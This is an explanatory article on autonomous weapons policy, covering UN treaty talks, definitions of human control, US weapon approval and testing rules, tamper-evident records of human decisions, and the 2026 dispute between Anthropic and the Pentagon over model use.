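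An inspector could check most of these features. The ship's gun would probably pass, because its crew watches it and can stop it. The drone would pass only on a generous reading, in which limits set before launch count as supervision and a self-destruct timer counts as a way to intervene. A strict reading would rule out any search that continues after the link fails. Under this text, the disagreement is therefore over the meaning of "supervision" instead of "appropriate", which is easier to argue about because everyone can see whether a link exists.

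According to Liang, the Senate text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them. It would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If control in advance depends on verification, such a cut would weaken human control even with no change in policy. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

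### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It considers human control important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes, and it argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. Türkiye took a similar position a week earlier. According to a United Nations transcript, it does not accept that references to human control create new legal standards or require constant direct control in every phase of an attack. India said it would support more talks but opposed stigmatising the technology.

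There is a reasonable case for this view. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks and requires commanders to take feasible precautions, so a commander who sent the drone towards the town without knowing its error rate would probably be breaking the law. A new rule might also become outdated, or ban a weapon that would have hurt fewer people than the artillery used in its place. However, existing law contains no figure or procedure for deciding how much a commander must know about a weapon. If each state decides this for itself, one may demand 3,000 trials and another may accept the manufacturer's claims. Austria warned the meeting that many different national approaches could undermine the law.

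The United States takes a middle position. It praised the September report for explaining human judgment and control, and asked for more work on how existing law applies and on when states should review modified weapons. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practices. Such exchanges could spread good testing methods, but no state would have to describe a weapon that had failed.

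The ICRC wants to add new rules to existing law that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that, at a UN meeting that May, most of the states calling for a treaty wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems.

The word "unpredictable" is hard to apply because a tester can predict that the drone will make about five mistaken attacks in 24 hours but not which vehicles it will hit. The December 2025 draft avoids part of this difficulty by prohibiting the use of weapons when people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". Under this wording, a commander might lawfully use a drone over an empty desert but not beside a town. Its makers could not verify that it is predictable for every mission at once, because its predictability would depend on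 the circumstances of each mission.

The experts could not agree on such terms. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the group's chair explains that some delegations did not regard the terms in the paragraph on understanding these weapons as agreed legal terms. He also changed a requirement that people understand a weapon to a requirement that it "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. This is a large concession, because a manual that nobody has read would meet the new requirement. The final report then dropped "predictability" and "reliability", as Human Rights Watch complained.

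Campaigners want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and regulates the others. Some of them acknowledge that "meaningful human control" is vague. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group Article 36 called such phrases an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific rules. Those rules would address many of the same issues as the limits on the drone and the tests that support them.

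The ICRC's proposal on target types shows how a specific rule can make verification easier. Testers can measure how often a weapon mistakes a lorry for a warship, but they have no set of correct answers for whether a lorry is a lawful target. Some legal questions would remain under the rule, since a tank crew can surrender, and it would forbid some otherwise lawful attacks. The states that drop such rules from the text leave their commanders with more freedom but harder judgments to make in advance.

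### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons debated these positions at its Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November. They hold a review conference every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) describes the previous one as producing only a vague mandate to consider proposals over ten days in 2022. The experts then met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and the new conference could build on their report.

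Support for a treaty had been growing. By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate, although voting for a resolution there probably commits a government to less. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed treaty negotiations. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

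The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press. Some delegations even objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

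Early on Saturday 21 November, the parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

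Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have to produce an instrument instead of just discussing one, but the states that opposed a treaty can still block it in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes. The United States had asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups for technical questions. Such subgroups could take up the points that France listed as unfinished, including the technical features of tests and legal reviews of modified weapons.

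States that want binding rules sooner could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. They would not need the consent of the United States or Russia, but neither would have to join. India, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the discussion between forums.

### Checking what another country does

Even if all states agreed on a rule, outsiders would find it hard to check who obeyed it. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they can't tell from a drone's airframe whether an operator approves its attacks. A crew could show inspectors a drone that is set to wait for approval, then change the setting before an attack later that day.

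The experts' new definition addresses part of this problem. Their chair explained on 4 September that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A drone that can attack by itself is therefore an autonomous weapon even while its operator approves every strike. The chair also said that a group of targets counts as chosen by people only if people identified that specific group, such as a particular formation. A drone that itself selects which objects in a class to attack, such as military lorries in an area, falls within the definition.

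Inspectors applying a definition based on capability don't need to find out which mode a crew used, but the definition covers many weapons that crews normally control by hand. Most states would not ban all of these weapons, so the rules would have to govern how people use them, and inspectors would again need to find out which mode the crew used. A software update can also change a weapon's capability, so inspectors who had read a drone's code would need to know later that it was still running the same code. Türkiye has stated for the record that nothing in the September report requires states to share source code or training data.

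Some arms-control researchers have therefore proposed that armed forces keep tamper-evident records of human decisions. For the drone, the record would contain the area, the time limit, the target type, the software version, the name of the person who approved them and the information that person had. A computer would turn this record into a short code called a hash. Changing a single letter of the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the record from the hash, especially if the record includes a long random number to prevent guessing.

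Before launch, the armed force would deposit the hash with an outside body, which would learn nothing about the mission from it. Suppose the drone destroys a bus that evening, three kilometres outside its permitted area. Investigators ask for the record and calculate its hash. If it matches the deposited hash, they know that nobody widened the recorded area after the attack, and they can compare the limits with the place where the bus was hit. They can do this even if the drone and its memory are lost, but a record of an approval given during the flight may exist only on equipment that the force controls.

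A matching hash proves that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true when it was made. An officer can enter the name of a commander who never looked at the mission, and the hash doesn't show whether an approval was careful or took 20 seconds. A force could also deposit two records with different limits and later reveal the more convenient one. To make this harder, each record could include a serial number and the hash of the previous record, so that investigators who see part of the sequence can tell if a record is missing. If nobody recorded a launch, the sequence would still have no gap, and only wreckage or witnesses could reveal the launch.

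Governments would also have to agree to open the records. The Senate committee's text would require American forces to keep data about target selection, but the rule would cover only American weapons. The experts' December 2025 draft leaves investigations to each state's "internal mechanisms", so a government accused of an unlawful attack would investigate itself.

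## Approving a weapon for use and testing it again after changes

Before a commander can set the limits of an attack, officials have to decide whether the armed forces may use the weapon. The United States publishes its rules for this decision but not the decisions themselves. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires tests and a legal review for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons twice, first before formal development, which starts roughly when a design leaves the laboratory, and again before troops use the weapon in operations.

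Laboratory research needs no such approval. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, also told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The exemptions depend mainly on what a weapon attacks and whether someone supervises it:

| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
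|---|---|---|
| Missile that attacks only a target the crew has selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Gun that defends a staffed base against incoming drones, with a crew able to stop it | No | Supervised defence against objects |
| The same gun defending an uncrewed ship, with a remote supervisor | No | Supervised defence against objects |
| Device that automatically jams enemy drones | No | Non-lethal, and aimed at objects |
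| The base gun, set to fire at the people who launch the drones | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
| Drone that searches farmland for lorries without a link | Yes | Nobody selects its targets or supervises it |

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. Software that only proposes targets therefore gets no senior review, though it might under the broader definition that Bondar and Mande propose in the CSIS paper.

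Automatic defensive guns are exempt from a special review, which makes sense because navies have used them for decades. A gun qualifies only if its crew can stop it in time, so someone has to measure the decision time. The exemption also covers many of the fastest weapons, whose supervisors have the least time to act. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding.

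### The two senior reviews

The first reviewers are the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the weapon is designed to finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intends and, if it can't, to stop or ask an operator. They also check that the test plans account for an enemy who tries to defeat the weapon.

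Before the weapon is fielded, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research among the reviewers, who look at results. Testers must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Somebody must also be ready to monitor it in service.

The directive sets no passing standard for any of this. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any for autonomous weapons. Two groups of reviewers could reach different decisions from the same test report without breaking a rule.

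The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if a military need is urgent, but the separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders saw the earlier version of the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. This suggests that the review discouraged some projects before anyone submitted them, but not whether those projects deserved to go ahead.

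### Legal review in the United States and Britain

Lawyers reviewing a new weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at lawful targets. They can answer mostly from the design if the weapon is a rifle, but they need test results for the drone that searches farmland, because whether its users can direct it at lawful targets depends on how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. The American procedure calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development, when few test results exist, and a completed review before fielding.

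Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires Britain and the other parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol and reviews new weapons under its own policy. Military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre carry out Britain's reviews, and ministry rules on military AI issued in 2024 also require named senior officers to take responsibility for the use of AI.

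Article 36 does not specify what tests a weapon must pass, so British lawyers face the same question about the searching drone as American lawyers. Neither country routinely publishes its reviews. Comparing the written rules therefore can't show which country would be more likely to reject the drone.

### Operational testing

Operational testers give the weapon to ordinary military users in realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the detailed American rules for testing systems that use AI in this way. Its most useful requirement is an independent set of test data that the developers never see and that shares no examples with their training data.

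Without that separation, a score can be too high. If one in five test pictures also appeared in the training data, a recogniser that labels all of those correctly but only 80% of the others would score 84%. The independent data must also include unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs, and testers are supposed to add to this data over time.

Testers have to examine the whole system as well as the model. For example, engineers often compress a model to fit a weapon's small computer, and the compressed version may behave differently from the one that passed its tests on a larger machine. Testers must also check whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Such checks would have addressed the gap in the Patriot tests, where the Army assumed operators would catch the software's mistakes.

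But the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the procedures for testing them are not mature. It therefore does not cover the agents that flew the X-62A in dogfights or the language-model agents that the Pentagon wants to use in its headquarters. If such systems become part of a weapon, they still have to meet the directive's general requirement for rigorous testing, but their testers have no detailed published procedure to follow.

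### The update that President Trump ordered

Trump's memorandum of June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by early September and a review every year. The Pentagon had apparently not published the update by early December. It could have met the deadline by issuing the update privately, as it issued its targeting doctrine in April, but outsiders cannot tell what has changed until a text is public.

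The memorandum indicates some of what the update should contain. Officials must speed up the adoption of AI and remove unnecessary barriers, but also ensure that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". A weapon that a supervisor can correct only after its first mistaken shot might meet that definition. The memorandum also gives intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

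A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive's 2023 text does not require an operator in the loop, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that fire without an operator's permission.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worries that the Pentagon will change the policy without thinking through the consequences. Horowitz is less concerned, because he expects the military to want reliable weapons whatever the directive requires. Commanders have reason to avoid weapons that miss or endanger their own troops, but they may learn much less about mistakes that harm civilians in places their forces never visit.

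### Fewer people to check the tests

Reviewers depend on the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major American weapons and certain others. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the cuts streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list.

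The remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to watch, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They think the cuts make it more likely that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The auditors themselves concluded that the office can now examine programmes in less breadth and depth. The staff may judge the cuts harshly because they have just lost colleagues, and the auditors' summary does not name a defective weapon that got through, though undocumented shortcomings are hard to identify.

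For a second report, published on 14 October 2026, the GAO surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

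Ten projects are too few to describe all 300. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. Six officials reported identifying risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, because a team that looks for risks usually finds some.

The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage.

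The work of approving and retesting weapons will probably grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed weapons to begin work by October 2027 and to build them quickly and in large numbers.

### The case for faster approval

While officials study a new defence, the people it could protect remain exposed. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. In a memorandum on counter-drone systems dated 28 September 2026, Hegseth made a similar argument and required officials to treat delay as an operational risk. "The Department will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones," he wrote, as quoted in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

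According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, if an official does not answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office, though silence does not count as approval. Lawyers should normally finish their reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. If one part of the armed forces has already tested a system, others facing the same threat must use those results. Officials must also issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.

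Much of this is sensible. A second service learns little by repeating an identical test, and some counter-drone systems are sensors, which need far less scrutiny than guns. According to the Pentagon's announcement, apparently reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum also does not authorise anyone to compromise public safety.

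But the incentives favour approval. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, while the published summaries mention no similar duty for approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". The corrected version, dated 5 November, mainly changes who handles the legal work. It sends completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser to the Pentagon's general counsel, and drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel.

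Vincent's reports give no count of deaths caused by slow approvals, and no independent count appears to exist. The deaths in Jordan show that drones can kill people at a defended base, but they don't show that the approval process had delayed a weapon that would have saved them. A calculation can still show when faster approval would help.

Suppose that further testing would delay the drone gun by 100 days. One hostile drone arrives at a base in a war zone each week and kills one person on average unless the gun stops it. The gun stops 95% of these drones, so the delay would lead to about 14 deaths. But during those 100 days, 2,000 friendly aircraft would cross the gun's sector while it was in automatic mode. If each carries five people and a mistaken shot kills them all, fielding the gun early saves lives overall only if it shoots at fewer than about one friendly aircraft in 740.

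At a base in the United States that expects one such attack in ten years, the same delay leads to about 0.03 deaths. Fielding the gun early would then save lives only if it shot at fewer than about one friendly aircraft in 380,000. As earlier sections showed, few tests can support a claim that strong.

Delaying the same gun can therefore lead to many deaths in a war but very few in peacetime. Hegseth's memorandum is chiefly about bases and other sites at home, where the immediate danger is often surveillance. His argument is stronger there for jammers and sensors, whose errors seldom kill anyone, than for guns. In a war zone, a commander could also field the gun early and keep friendly aircraft out of its sector until the tests are finished.

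### Why approval cannot be final

Every approval rests on evidence about a particular version of a weapon, used against a particular kind of enemy by people with particular training, and any of these can change. Directive 3000.09 requires another senior review if a reviewed weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, but it does not define "substantially".

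Small changes can add up in software that is updated often. If each monthly update changes how the software labels 1% of a fixed set of pictures, every update looks minor. After a year, the current version could disagree with the approved one on as many as 12% of the pictures. Testers should therefore compare each update with the approved version as well as with the previous month's.

Even without a new senior review, testers must check that a change has not weakened critical safety features and identify any new operating states. A gun might have states such as "standby", "ready" and "firing", and engineers list which state can follow which. If an update changes that list, testers may have to repeat operational tests of the whole system. The standby rule, an untested change of this kind, contributed to the second Patriot shootdown in 2003.

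### Which tests to repeat

Suppose that the drone gun has a camera with a learned recogniser, and engineers retrain it to identify a new enemy drone. The angle sensor that keeps the gun within its sector is on a separate circuit. The table compares this update with two changes that leave the gun itself untouched:

| Earlier evidence | Retrained recogniser | Enemy drones fly just above the trees | New crew |
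|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot fire outside its sector | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
| Stops within one second of an order | Short check | Carries over | Carries over |
| Stops 19 drones in 20 | Repeat | Repeat with low drones | Short check |
| Seldom fires at friendly aircraft | Repeat | Carries over if nobody changes the settings | Short check |
| Crew catches 90% of the gun's mistakes | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

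The sector limit carries over because the recogniser cannot affect the angle sensor. Testers still need to confirm that the engineers changed nothing else, which they can do by comparing hashes of the other software before and after the change. The stop order needs a short check because the new recogniser might use more of the computer's time and slow its response to the order.

To show again that the gun stops 19 drones in 20, testers need 59 engagements without a miss, which takes two days at 30 a day. To check the risk to friendly aircraft, they can start by replaying recordings. Suppose the old recogniser made 100 mistakes on 10,000 recorded objects, and the new one corrects 40 of these but makes ten new ones. Accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.3%, but if eight of the ten new mistakes are helicopters labelled as drones, the gun has become more dangerous to friendly aircraft. Testers therefore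 have to look at each case where the two versions disagree.

The crew needs retesting as well, because the new recogniser makes different mistakes from the ones they have learned to expect. If they caught all 29 planted errors, that would again support the claim that they catch 90% of errors. Crews also face alerts they have never seen if the enemy changes tactics.

The whole programme might take a week or two. It would not show again that the gun shoots at no more than one friendly aircraft in 1,000, because monthly updates leave no time for the 2,995 trials needed. Designers can avoid some of this work by using parts that seldom change, such as a transponder check and a closed sector, to protect friendly aircraft, and by limiting frequent updates to the recogniser.

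Retesting a weapon after changes depends on knowing what changed. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, rules that took effect in September 2026 require a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software.

### Monitoring, incident reports and expiry dates

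Unlike software changes, which are recorded, an enemy's new tactics come without notice. Manual 5000.101 therefore requires testers to help detect "data drift", when the inputs a system receives in service stop resembling those in its tests. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when something goes wrong.

If the gun's recogniser failed to identify 2% of objects in testing, a base should expect about four unidentified objects in every 200. A sudden rise to 18 would almost certainly mean that something had changed, such as the weather, the camera or the enemy's drones, but the rise would not show whether the gun had made wrong decisions. Some failures also leave nothing in the log. For example, if drones above the trees go undetected, the crew learns about them only when they hit something.

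Sharing reports between bases helps identify rare failures, which a single base may not see for more than a year. Near misses, such as a crew stopping the gun just before it fires at a helicopter, are likely to be more common and can reveal the same fault before anyone dies. The repository proposed in the Senate's defence bill would collect such reports, but its value would depend on whether crews report mistakes that might embarrass them or their commanders.

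Directive 3000.09 sets no expiry date for a weapon's approval. The annual review that Trump ordered covers the policy rather than individual weapons, so a weapon approved in 2026 could remain approved for decades if nobody judges that it has changed substantially. The time-limited approvals in Hegseth's memorandum could be a better model if they actually lapse. An approval might cover one software version for six months or until monitoring shows drift, whichever comes first. It should also specify what happens when it expires, since a base under attack can't go without its gun. For example, the rules could require a person to approve every shot until new tests are complete.

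### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An army and its supplier may disagree about whether a general-purpose AI model is fit for use in a weapon. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

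Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but that the best current models were not reliable enough to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

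Trump's June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It directs officials to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets it as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

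The Pentagon has a strong argument for having authority over how it uses a model. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and a commander can't plan around a supplier who might withdraw a model during a war. The ban on unapproved changes would also help testers, because a supplier's update can make earlier test results obsolete. But that authority doesn't make a model reliable. A use can be lawful in principle and still go wrong too often, and the phrase "any lawful use" doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

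Anthropic knows how its models were trained and where they tend to fail, but it does not know every mission or the alternative to using a model. It also has a commercial interest in its reputation. Its claim about reliability needs task-specific evidence as much as the opposite claim does.

Manual 5000.101 directs testers to seek contracts that give them access to a model's training data and internal parameters, but it doesn't apply to generative AI, and a company that sells the same model to many customers may refuse such access. Neither side can therefore cite an established public test that would settle whether such a model is reliable enough for a weapon. Someone independent of both could develop one, but the Pentagon's operational test office, the obvious candidate, now has fewer people to do it.
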